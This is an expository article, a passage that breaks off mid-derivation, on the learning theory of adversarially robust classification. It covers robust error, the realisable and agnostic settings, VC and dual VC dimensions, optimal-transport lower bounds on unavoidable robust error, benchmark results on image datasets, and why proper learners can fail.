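# Agnostic and realisable robust learning: what changes when no classifier has zero robust error

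## Robust error and the two settings

Adversarially robust learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies classifiers whose inputs someone may tamper with. A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "abnormal" or "normal" to a medical scan. Neural networks that classify ordinary images very accurately often fail on images with tiny changes, sometimes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. They also occur in the physical world. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) mentions small stickers on traffic signs that fool a self-driving car.

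The basic question is how many labelled examples a learning algorithm needs before its classifier withstands adversarial changes to its inputs. The answer depends heavily on whether the set of classifiers being considered contains one that makes no mistakes even under attack. If it does, the problem is realisable, and the learner can discard any classifier that fails on even one training example. The agnostic setting does not assume that such a classifier exists, so the learner can only try to come close to the best one in the set.

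### The robust loss

Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of possible inputs and let the labels be 0 and 1. Labelled examples $(x, y)$ come from an unknown probability distribution $D$. A class $H$ is a fixed collection of classifiers $h: \mathcal X \to \{0,1\}$, such as all neural networks of a given architecture. Two much smaller classes on the real line, thresholds and intervals, are enough for the illustrations here. The threshold at $a$ gives label 1 to every $x \ge a$ and label 0 to the rest. The interval $[a,b]$ gives label 1 to every point inside it and label 0 to the rest.

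The perturbation set $U(x)$ contains the inputs that an adversary may substitute for $x$ at test time. The usual choice is all points within some distance $r$ of $x$. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives the example of images in which each pixel value may change by at most a small amount. The theory allows almost any $U$, including sets with no geometric structure, but it assumes that the learner knows $U$. The examples below also assume that $x$ belongs to $U(x)$, so the adversary may leave the input unchanged.

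The robust loss of $h$ on an example is 1 if some point of $U(x)$ gets a label other than $y$, and 0 otherwise. The robust error is its expected value on the distribution:

$$R_U(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{there is a } z \in U(x) \text{ with } h(z) \ne y\big].$$

A classifier $h$ makes a robust error on $x$ if it misclassifies even one point in $U(x)$, however rare that point would be among random perturbations. The adversary chooses $z$ from $U(x)$ with full knowledge of $h$. If $U(x)$ contains only $x$, the robust error equals the ordinary error.

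A classifier $h$ incurs a robust loss on an example $x$ if it mislabels $x$, or if it labels $x$ correctly but changes its answer somewhere in $U(x)$. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) therefore write the robust error as the sum of ordinary error and "boundary error", the probability that $h$ labels an example correctly but a permitted perturbation can change its answer.

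The boundary term can reach its maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes as wide as the perturbation radius, with labels that alternate from one stripe to the next. The classifier that follows the stripes has ordinary error 0, but its robust error is 1 because every point lies within one radius of a border. A classifier that always answers 1 has ordinary and robust error of 1/2, which is the lowest robust error possible on this distribution.

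This loss compares $h(z)$ with the label of the original $x$, on the assumption that a permitted perturbation never changes the right answer. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, call this the stability notion of robustness. Other researchers compare $h(z)$ with the true label of $z$ itself. Gourdeau and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that this more natural-sounding comparison rules out learning guarantees that hold for every distribution. The stability notion allows such guarantees, but a badly chosen $U$ can impose contradictory requirements.

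The training data here are clean. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) stress in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that the learner sees independent examples from $D$ and the adversary acts only afterwards, on test inputs. Attacks that corrupt the training set are a separate subject with its own models.

### Two definitions of success

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is the framework for counting how many examples a learner needs. The learner receives $m$ independent examples from $D$ and outputs a classifier $\hat h$. The accuracy $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error, and the confidence parameter $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the learner fails to achieve it. With $\delta = 0.01$, the learner must succeed with probability at least 99% over the random sample. The sample complexity is the smallest $m$ for which some learner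 meets these requirements on every distribution that the setting allows.

What counts as success depends on the best robust error in the class,

$$R^* = \inf_{h \in H} R_U(h),$$

where the infimum is the lowest value that members of $H$ attain or approach. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro gave the definitions that later papers use:

| | Realisable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions covered | those with $R^* = 0$ | all |
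| Goal, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | $R_U(\hat h) \le \varepsilon$ | $R_U(\hat h) \le R^* + \varepsilon$ |
| With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | robust error at most 0.05 | robust error at most 0.35 if $R^* = 0.30$ |

An agnostic guarantee bounds only the excess robust error, $R_U(\hat h) - R^*$. If $R^*$ is high, a learner can satisfy the agnostic definition and still produce a classifier whose robust error is too high for deployment.

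The 2019 definition of the realisable setting requires a member of $H$ with robust error exactly 0. The newer papers use the slightly weaker condition $R^* = 0$, where $R^*$ is the infimum of the robust error over $H$. For example, suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and all have label 1, the adversary cannot change them, and $H$ contains the threshold at every positive $a$ but not the one at 0. The threshold at $a$ has error $a$, so the infimum is 0 but no member of $H$ reaches it. The difference between the definitions matters little in practice, because even under the weaker one, some member of $H$ fits the sample without a robust mistake with probability 1. This is because a classifier with robust error $\eta$ makes a mistake somewhere in a sample of size $m$ with probability at most $m\eta$, and $H$ contains classifiers with arbitrarily small $\eta$.

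A perfect robust fit on the training data does not prove that $R^* = 0$. Gourdeau and colleagues call a sample "robustly realizable" if some member of $H$ fits it with no robust mistakes, and a small sample can have this property by luck even when $R^*$ is large.

### Three causes of a positive best robust error

Suppose a distribution on the real line puts probability 1/2 on the point 0.4 with label 0 and probability 1/2 on the point 0.6 with label 1, and the adversary can move an input by at most 0.05. The perturbation sets are $[0.35, 0.45]$ and $[0.55, 0.65]$. The threshold at 0.5 labels every point in the left set 0 and every point in the right set 1, so its robust error is 0 and the distribution is robustly realisable.

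If the radius increases to 0.15, the sets become $[0.25, 0.55]$ and $[0.45, 0.75]$, which overlap on $[0.45, 0.55]$. The adversary can now move either point to 0.5, so whatever label a classifier gives 0.5, one of the two examples incurs a loss. This holds for every function on the line, so no class $H$ can do better than $R^* = 1/2$, which a constant classifier attains. The same conflict first occurs at radius 0.1, where the two sets touch.

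The argument applies to any two examples with different labels and intersecting perturbation sets. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) illustrates this conflict with two overlapping balls. With only two points, the lowest possible robust error can be calculated by hand, but on real data researchers have to estimate it.

At radius 0.15, the choice among ordinary classifiers also starts to matter. The thresholds at 0.5 and 0.45 both have ordinary error 0. The one at 0.5 fails on both examples under attack, because each perturbation set contains points on the wrong side of it. The one at 0.45 gives label 1 to all of $[0.45, 0.75]$, so it fails only on the left-hand example. Here one classifier is optimal for both kinds of error, but this is not true in general. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, construct distributions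 with deterministic labels and a gap between the two classes, where a slightly too large radius makes the best robust classifier and the best ordinary classifier disagree on half of the probability mass. They conclude that the radius should depend on the data and vary across the input space. The results discussed here take $U$ as given.

A positive $R^*$ can also come from the class alone. Suppose the points 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 each have probability 1/3, with labels 0, 1 and 0, and the radius is back to 0.05. The perturbation sets are far apart, but a threshold switches only once, from 0 to 1, so it cannot produce the pattern 0, 1, 0. The best thresholds fail on one of the three points, so $R^* = 1/3$. If $H$ is the class of intervals instead, $[0.3, 0.7]$ classifies every point in the perturbation sets correctly, so $R^* = 0$.

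In that example thresholds fail even without an adversary. A class can also contain a classifier with zero ordinary error but none with zero robust error, even when the perturbation sets are disjoint, so ordinary realisability does not imply robust realisability. This happens for the earlier points 0.4 and 0.6 with radius 0.05 if $H$ contains only the thresholds at 0.42 and 0.58. Both classify the two points correctly, but the adversary can push 0.4 up past the first threshold and 0.6 down past the second. Each therefore has robust error 1/2, while the threshold at 0.5, which is not in $H$, has robust error 0.

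Label noise is the remaining cause. Suppose the point 0.4 has label 0 in 90% of cases and label 1 in the other 10%, as when radiologists disagree about the same scan. The point 0.6 always has label 1, the radius is 0.05, and each point again has probability 1/2. The threshold at 0.5 now has robust error 0.05, and no function has a lower robust error. The Bayes error is the lowest ordinary error that any function can reach. A classifier's robust error is never below its ordinary error, so $R^*$ is never below the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) also derives this bound.

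Noise is the overlap problem at radius zero, because two examples with the same input and different labels have identical perturbation sets. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) nevertheless treats uncertain labels and forced agreement between neighbours as separate sources of unavoidable error. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A smaller radius removes overlap between distinct points but does not reduce noise. A larger class of classifiers helps with neither problem. It helps only when the original class is too limited to achieve zero robust error, and it generally takes more examples to learn.

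### VC dimension and its dual

The standard measure of a class's size for this purpose is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

Thresholds have $d = 1$ because they can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Intervals have $d = 2$ because they can produce all four labellings of two points, but not the pattern 1, 0, 1 on three points. The class of all functions on $M$ points has $d = M$.

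A finite VC dimension $d$ also limits the number of labellings of sets with more than $d$ points. On ten points, thresholds produce 11 labellings out of a possible 1,024. In general, a class with $d \ge 1$ produces at most $(en/d)^d$ labellings of $n \ge d$ points, where $e \approx 2.718$. This is the Sauer–Shelah lemma, and most sample bounds in the field use it at some step. In ordinary learning, without an adversary, a class is PAC learnable exactly when $d$ is finite.

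The VC dimension $d$ also determines how the number of examples needed for robust learning grows in the worst case. In August 2026, Montasser proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that a number of examples proportional to $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ is enough in the realisable setting, whatever the perturbation sets are. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same bound, together with one proportional to $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ for the agnostic setting. Neither bound can be improved by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning, the special case $U(x) = \{x\}$, already needs that many examples. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agnostic expression is 100 times the realisable one, and this difference is a large part of the benefit of assuming $R^* = 0$.

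Robust learning also involves a second dimension, the dual VC dimension $d^*$, which ordinary learners can mostly ignore. Kleer and Simon (2021), in *Primal and Dual Combinatorial Dimensions*, describe it using a table with one row for each classifier, one column for each point, and the label in each cell. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of columns in which the rows show every pattern of 0s and 1s. The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of rows and columns, so it is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every combination of labels appears in some column.

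Thresholds have $d^* = 1$. With thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7, the point 0.1 gets the answers (0, 0), the point 0.5 gets (1, 0) and the point 0.9 gets (1, 1), but no point gets (0, 1) because anything above 0.7 is also above 0.3. Intervals have $d^* = 2$. Two overlapping intervals can produce all four combinations, but three intervals cut the line into at most seven pieces. The two outermost pieces have the same answers, so at most six of the eight required combinations occur.

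For some classes $d^*$ is exponentially larger than $d$. *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (2026) gives an example. Let the inputs be all subsets of $\{1, \dots, k\}$ with $k = 2^r$, and let classifier $i$ give label 1 to the subsets that contain $i$. Shattering $q$ inputs takes at least $2^q$ classifiers, and there are only $k$, so $d$ is at most $r$, and in fact equals $r$. Any combination of answers from all $k$ classifiers occurs at some input, namely the subset containing the indices of the classifiers that answer 1, so $d^* = k = 2^r$. With $r = 10$, $d$ is 10 and $d^*$ is 1,024.

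The gap cannot be much wider than this, because Patrick Assouad proved in 1983 that $d^* \le 2^{d+1} - 1$. $d^*$ can also be smaller than $d$. Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026) show in *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* that the class of all functions on $M$ points has $d = M$ but a $d^*$ of only $\log_2 M$, rounded down. The two numbers are close for many classes used in practice, and Montasser gives halfspaces, which split space with a flat boundary, as an example where they are equal.

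The dual dimension $d^*$ matters because robust learners often take a majority vote over many classifiers. A small random selection of these classifiers can replace the full set only if its vote reflects the full vote at every input simultaneously, including any input an adversary might pick. A selection of size proportional to $d^*$ is enough.

### Robust empirical risk minimisation, proper and improper learners

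The most direct way to learn is to choose the classifier in $H$ with the fewest robust mistakes on the sample. This is robust empirical risk minimisation, or RERM:

$$\hat h \in \arg\min_{h \in H} \; \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf 1\big[\text{there is a } z \in U(x_i) \text{ with } h(z) \ne y_i\big].$$

Practitioners approximately minimise robust error on the training set by adversarial training, in which they search for damaging perturbations of each training example and train the network to label the perturbed examples correctly.

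RERM can have more than one solution. Suppose the sample consists of the points 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with labels 0, 1 and 0, the radius is 0.05, and $H$ is the class of thresholds. Any threshold above 0.15 and up to 0.45 makes one robust mistake, at 0.9. Any threshold above 0.95 also makes one, at 0.5. RERM may return either kind, although the two kinds disagree on every point between 0.45 and 0.95. Ties also occur in the realisable setting, but there every tied classifier is correct on all the perturbation sets of the sample.

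RERM is a proper learner, which means it always outputs a member of $H$. An improper learner may output any function, and typically outputs a majority vote of members of $H$. Voting over thresholds produces no new functions, and the majority of three thresholds is the middle one. But a majority vote of intervals may not be an interval. For example, the majority vote of $[0, 0.6]$, $[0.1, 0.2]$ and $[0.4, 0.5]$ is 1 exactly on $[0.1, 0.2] \cup [0.4, 0.5]$.

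An improper learner still competes only with the best member of $H$, so the definition of $R^*$ does not change. Proper learners succeed in ordinary learning whenever $d$ is finite, but Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that in robust learning they can fail on a class with $d = 1$ even when $R^* = 0$. Both of the 2026 bounds use improper learners.

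## When no classifier can have zero robust error

The assumption $R^* = 0$ combines two claims. The first is that some function, whether or not it is in $H$, has zero robust error on this distribution. The second is that $H$ contains such a function or comes arbitrarily close to one. The first claim depends only on the distribution and the perturbation sets, so it can be false regardless of the choice of $H$.

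Let $R_{\text{all}}$ be the lowest robust error that any function can reach or approach. It is never above $R^*$, because the members of $H$ are among those functions. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) recommends this kind of lower bound as a benchmark for trained models, since it is easier to compute than the best value within a class such as a family of neural networks. If $R_{\text{all}}$ is positive, no class makes the distribution robustly realisable. If $R_{\text{all}}$ is 0 but $R^*$ is positive, $R^*$ is positive only because of the choice of $H$.

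### Matching the two classes

For two equally common classes, $R_{\text{all}}$ has an exact formula. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves it for general perturbation sets, and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof for perturbations within a fixed distance.

In the earlier two-point example, the perturbation sets overlapped, so every classifier failed on at least one of the two points. The same argument applies to larger samples. Suppose we pair examples of one class with examples of the other so that no example appears in two pairs. Every classifier then makes at least one separate mistake for each pair whose perturbation sets overlap. The number of overlapping pairs is therefore a lower bound on the number of mistakes, and the matching with the most overlapping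 pairs gives the best such bound.

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that looks for the cheapest way to match one distribution with another. Here a pair costs 0 if its perturbation sets overlap and 1 if they do not. If $C$ is the lowest average cost of matching the whole of one class with the whole of the other, then

$$R_{\text{all}} = \frac{1 - C}{2}.$$

Suppose each class has 10 examples, and every example has probability 1/20. One example with label 1 overlaps four examples with label 0, and two more examples with label 1 each overlap one further example with label 0. There are six overlapping pairs, but a matching can use the first example only once, so the largest matching contains three of them. Pairing off the remaining examples gives seven pairs with a cost of 1 each, so $C = 0.7$ and $R_{\text{all}} = 0.15$, which is three mistakes in 20.

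A classifier can reach this value. It gives up the label-1 example that conflicts with four others, and one example from each of the two remaining pairs. The other 17 examples do not conflict with each other, so the classifier can answer 0 on the perturbation sets of the remaining label-0 examples and 1 everywhere else. In general, the number of examples that one must give up equals the size of the largest matching. This is the König–Egerváry theorem of graph theory, and Bhagoji and colleagues point out that their formula is essentially the same theorem when the number of possible inputs is finite. For a restricted class, the formula gives only a lower bound on $R^*$, and it does not determine how much computation is needed to find a good classifier.

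When perturbation sets are balls of radius $r$, two of them overlap if their centres are at most $2r$ apart. With $r = 0$, the formula gives the Bayes error. $R_{\text{all}}$ reaches 1/2, no better than guessing, when there is a full matching in which the points of every pair are at most $2r$ apart.

Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the case of two normal distributions with the same spread. In one dimension, with means at −4 and 4 and standard deviation 1, the best classifier splits the line at 0. Its robust error at radius $r$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $4 - r$. This is about 0.003% with no adversary, 0.13% at radius 1, 2.3% at radius 2 and 50% at radius 4. The error is never 0, because the two bell curves overlap however far apart their means are.

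With three or more classes, matching pairs of examples is no longer enough to find the lowest possible error. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) consider three equally likely examples, one from each class. If all three perturbation sets share a point, the adversary can move every example there, and the lowest possible error is 2/3. If each pair of sets overlaps but no point is common to all three, a deterministic classifier still gets only one example right. But a classifier that tosses a coin between the two candidate labels in each overlap gets every example right half the time, so its error is 1/2. Tossing coins doesn't lower the minimum error when there are only two classes. Dai and colleagues compute the minimum error in the general case with a linear program that has one constraint for each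 group of examples whose perturbation sets share a point.

### Distances between classes in image data

For images, the first check is whether examples of different classes are close enough to conflict, which requires a distance of at most twice the attack radius. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance from every training and test image in four standard datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. Distance here means the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

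| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Twice the radius | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The training figure for SVHN leaves out three of 73,257 images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet has a similar handful of exceptions.

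On data with such gaps, a function that gives every input the label of the nearest example has zero robust error. A perturbed image lies within $r$ of its original and more than $r$ from every image of another class, so the nearest example always has the right label. Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for distributions, using a function that measures distances to all the images that can occur in each class. They also built neural networks that were accurate and robust on some of these datasets, as evidence that the function need not be unusual.

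Computed values of $R_{\text{all}}$ agree with these distances. Pydi and Jog applied the matching formula to two CIFAR-10 classes, cats and dogs, and found that $R_{\text{all}}$ stayed at 0 up to a radius of 40/255, compared with the usual radius of 8/255 (0.031). Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of two classes and limited the adversary by the straight-line distance between images, which produces conflicts sooner. The gap between $R_{\text{all}}$ and the error of adversarially trained networks widened as the radius grew. On CIFAR-10, training stopped converging beyond a radius of 1.5.

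The gap is wider with more classes. Dai and colleagues used planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images of each. At a radius where the lowest possible error was near 0, a network trained with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, could not get its error much below 0.6. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have an error of 0.67. They also looked at classifiers with certified robustness, for which software proves that no permitted perturbation changes the answer. The best such classifiers for all ten CIFAR-10 classes had errors of 0.6 at radius 1 and 0.8 at radius 2, while the computed minimum on the training data was 0 at both. They suggest that the set of networks may be too limited or that the training procedure may fail to find the good ones.

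### What a finite sample can prove

All these zeros are values for a particular collection of images, which can give stronger evidence that $R_{\text{all}}$ is positive than that it is zero. One genuine conflict proves that $R_{\text{all}}$ is positive, because if it were zero, a perfect robust fit to the collection would exist with probability 1. Taken literally, the duplicates with conflicting labels in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet therefore prove that $R_{\text{all}}$ is positive for those two datasets, although the unavoidable error they establish may be only a few thousandths of a percent.

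A sample without conflicts, however large, does not prove that some classifier has zero robust error. If we draw ten points from each class in the bell-curve example with means at −4 and 4, and the radius is 1, there is a probability of at least 97% that no two points conflict. The matching formula then gives 0 on the sample, although the true value is 0.13%. The formula tends to underestimate because it gives the error of the best function for the sample, which on average is no higher than $R_{\text{all}}$ for the distribution.

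Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that images of different classes may come close together in the full distribution, but too rarely to appear in test sets. The CIFAR-10 data partly support this. None of the 10,000 test images comes within twice the attack radius of a training image from another class, so with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of new images would come that close to one. But $R_{\text{all}}$ depends on conflicts with every image that could occur, and the 50,000 training images are a very sparse sample of those.

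Any estimate for the full distribution needs an assumption about images outside the dataset, and that assumption can change the estimate substantially. When Pydi and Jog replaced each CIFAR-10 image with a normal distribution centred on it, with a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes, the lower bound on robust error at a straight-line radius of 3 rose from 0 to 0.25. The higher bound is right for someone who trains and tests on images with that much random noise. For ordinary photographs, it is reliable only to the extent that the noisy versions resemble them.

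The same issue affects the ceiling that *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* derives for CIFAR-10. The paper gives 67.49% as the highest certified accuracy any classifier can reach, which would leave little room for improvement over the 62.84% that existing methods had achieved by 2023. The reasoning is sound in outline. A random perturbation does at most as much harm as the worst one, so the Bayes error of randomly perturbed data is a lower bound on robust error. But calculating that Bayes error requires an estimate of the probability of every possible image, which the paper obtains by spreading some probability around each image in the dataset, much as Pydi and Jog do. With 3,072 pixel values per image, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how widely the method spreads the probability.

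The paper also mainly uses a stricter definition of robustness, under which a classifier fails at an input whenever the label there is uncertain at all. In the earlier example of label noise, this raises the lowest possible error from 0.05 to 0.5. The paper notes that accuracies measured in the usual way can exceed its bounds. The 67.49% is therefore weak evidence that a third of CIFAR-10 cannot be classified robustly. A companion paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, relaxes the requirement by letting a classifier fail on a small share of the perturbations of each input. Some error is still unavoidable, but its lower bound equals the bound for full robustness at a much smaller radius.

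Results about images in general can mislead in the same way. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) considers the space of all possible pixel arrays, where the distance from an image to another class becomes vanishingly small relative to typical distances as images get larger. Nearly all of these arrays are static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, so classes of photographs could still be far apart.

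### How far trained networks and people get

The most widely used measure of progress is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, beating the record at the time of 71.07%. Their network was trained with hundreds of millions of synthetic images and classified 93.68% of the unperturbed images correctly. Because a stronger attack might find more mistakes, 73.71% is an upper estimate of the network's true robust accuracy.

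The best network still fails on a quarter of the test set even though the classes are so far apart, partly because the nearest-example function requires all the images that can occur, and a learner has only a sample. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still lie closer to one of them than to the known examples of its own class. The distance between classes also doesn't determine how hard a dataset is. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), networks trained on variants of MNIST with the same distance between classes have robust accuracies ranging from 91.3% to 98.6%.

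Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much larger networks and more or better data could improve robust accuracy. They trained many networks of different sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or by their estimate about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

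Three members of the team and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, then labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. This estimate is generous because of that assumption and because the attack targeted the network, not human vision. Still, people's accuracy on the 2,629 images was about 25% lower than on the original versions, so the attack clearly changed what they saw.

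The team judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four labellers recognised the original class. Some had become ambiguous, and in 39% of the invalid images most labellers made the same mistake as the network, often because the picture now plainly showed something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

These figures divide the network's 26% error into two parts. About 19 percentage points come from images on which two of the four labellers, or one confident person, still gave the original label. Nothing suggests that this part, which is most of the total, is unavoidable. The other 7 points come from the invalid images, where the case for impossibility is stronger, though indirect. Human failure does not by itself put a lower bound on $R_{\text{all}}$. If a perturbed horse looks like a deer to everyone,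 a function can still label it "horse" without adding any error, provided that no real deer has a perturbation set containing the same picture. No deer in CIFAR-10 is close enough to the picture for that to happen. But if the picture really looks like a deer, someone could presumably photograph a deer so similar that its perturbation set would contain the picture too, and then no function could be robustly correct on both the horse and the deer.

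The levelling-off at 90% is even weaker evidence, because it comes from a long extrapolation for one family of networks trained in one way. A function outside that family could do better. On the available evidence, $R_{\text{all}}$ for natural images is likely positive but small, and the robust error of current networks is certainly far above it. In practice, whether or not $R_{\text{all}}$ is positive, there is no sign that the learner's class contains a classifier with zero robust error.

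### Judging a perturbed input by its own label

All of this assumes the stability notion of robustness, which keeps the label of the original input. Under the alternative, with a function $c$ that gives the true label of every possible input, the robust error of $h$ becomes

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\text{there is a } z \in U(x) \text{ with } h(z) \ne c(z)\big].$$

Pydi and Jog trace this version to Diochnos and colleagues (2018), who call it error-region risk, and Gourdeau and colleagues (2019), who call it exact-in-the-ball risk. They note that $c$ has an error of 0 at every radius. The lowest possible error is therefore 0, and if $H$ contains $c$, every distribution of inputs is robustly realisable. A horse that the adversary has turned into a deer no longer forces an error, because the right answer is now "deer". Bartoldson and colleagues move towards this definition by discarding invalid images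 from the benchmark.

This definition requires someone to know the correct label for every input the adversary can produce, including inputs that never occur naturally, and it does not allow noisy labels. The two points 0.4 and 0.6, with labels 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.15, also show why it rules out learning guarantees that hold for every distribution. The thresholds at 0.45 and 0.55 both fit these labels, so a learner that sees only the two points cannot tell which threshold is the true one. The thresholds disagree at 0.5, and the adversary can move either point there. Any label the learner chooses for 0.5 is wrong under one of the thresholds, and if that threshold is the true one, the learner's robust error is 1.

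## How learning works when some classifier has zero robust error

If $R^* = 0$, RERM returns a classifier with no robust mistakes on the sample. But for some classes, no proper learner, including RERM, can guarantee low robust error on new data, no matter how large the sample is. The learners that work for all classes of finite VC dimension combine several classifiers by vote.

### A class that no proper learner can learn

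Montasser and colleagues built their counterexample from classifiers that are wrong at very few points. In an example with 300 inputs, all the inputs have label 1 and their perturbation sets do not overlap. The class contains one classifier for every choice of 100 of these inputs. That classifier gives label 0 to one perturbation of each chosen input and label 1 to everything else, including the 300 original inputs. No two classifiers give label 0 to the same point, which is possible because a perturbation set such as a ball contains infinitely many points.

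The VC dimension of this class is 1. To shatter two points, it would need one classifier that answers (0, 0) and another that answers (0, 1), but no two classifiers in the class give label 0 to the same point. The robust mistakes are much less constrained. Each classifier has a robust loss of 1 on exactly 100 inputs, and for every set of 100 inputs, some classifier has its robust mistakes on exactly that set. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labellings of a fixed set of points, but it does not limit the patterns of robust mistakes, because the adversary can pick a different point against each classifier.

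Now suppose the distribution is uniform over 200 of the 300 inputs, chosen at random and unknown to the learner. The classifier that fails on the other 100 has zero robust error, so $R^* = 0$. After drawing 100 examples, a proper learner must output a classifier that fails on 100 of the 300 inputs. It can avoid failing on the inputs it has seen, but at least 200 are unseen, and each of these is among the distribution's 200 with probability at least 1/2. The learner's classifier therefore fails on at least 50 of the distribution's 200 inputs on average, which is an average robust error of at least 1/4.

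Since this is an average over all choices of the 200 inputs, at least one choice gives an expected robust error of 1/4 or more. For that choice, the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because a lower probability would make the expected robust error less than $\frac17 + \frac67\cdot\frac18 = \frac14$.

The same argument works with $3m$ inputs against a learner that sees $m$ examples. Montasser and colleagues then combined the constructions for all $m$, giving each its own group of inputs, and made every classifier fail on all inputs outside its group. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

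An improper learner can achieve zero robust error on the 300 inputs by taking the majority vote of any three different classifiers. At most one classifier outputs 0 at any point, so the vote is 1 everywhere. Each voter fails on a third of the inputs, but no two fail at the same perturbation. In other classes, many classifiers may err at the same perturbation, so the learner has to find voters that rarely err together.

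The class is artificial, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether any class of neural networks behaves like this. Adversarially trained networks often have a much higher robust error on new data than on their training data, as one would expect from the theorem, but that gap could have other causes, such as too little data.

### The 2019 learner: boosting and compression

In the same paper, Montasser and colleagues gave an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets. It looks for a vote that makes no robust mistakes on the sample and can be described using only a small part of the sample. Given a sample of $m$ examples, it proceeds as follows.

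1. Run RERM on every subset of $n$ examples, where $n$ is proportional to $d$. This produces at most $(em/n)^n$ classifiers, the candidates.
2. Inflate the sample by replacing each example with all of its perturbations, each with the example's label. A classifier with no ordinary mistakes on the inflated sample has no robust mistakes on the original one.
3. Reduce the inflated sample, which may be infinite, to finitely many representatives. If exactly the same candidates misclassify two perturbed points, one of the points is enough. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, with classifiers and points in swapped roles, leaves at most $(e^2m/d)^{d\,d^*}$ representatives.
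4. Boost the candidates. Boosting repeatedly picks a classifier that does reasonably well on a weighted dataset, then raises the weight of the points it got wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen candidates are right at every representative.
5. Sparsify the vote by drawing a number of the chosen candidates proportional to $d^*$ at random. With a suitable draw, the share of correct votes changes by less than 1/18 at every point. It therefore stays above $5/9 - 1/18 = 1/2$ at every representative, and the majority is still right.

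Boosting requires a candidate with weighted error below 1/3 for any weighting of the representatives. Such a candidate exists if $n$ is large enough. In that case, there are $n$ representatives such that every classifier in $H$ with weighted error of 1/3 or more misclassifies at least one of them. Each of these representatives is a perturbation of an original example. RERM on those original examples returns a candidate that correctly classifies all their perturbations, including the $n$ representatives, so its weighted error is below 1/3.

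The resulting vote robustly fits the sample, but the counterexample shows that a perfect robust fit doesn't guarantee low robust error on new examples. The guarantee comes from sample compression. Each voter is the output of RERM on $n$ examples, so $k$ examples determine the whole vote, where $k$ is of order $d\,d^*$.

Consider one particular choice of $k$ examples and the classifier they determine. If its robust error is above $\varepsilon$, it makes no robust mistake on the other $m-k$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}$. There are at most $m^k$ ordered choices. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that some $k$ examples determine and that fits the whole sample therefore has robust error at most

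$$\frac{k \ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}.$$

This gives a sample complexity of order

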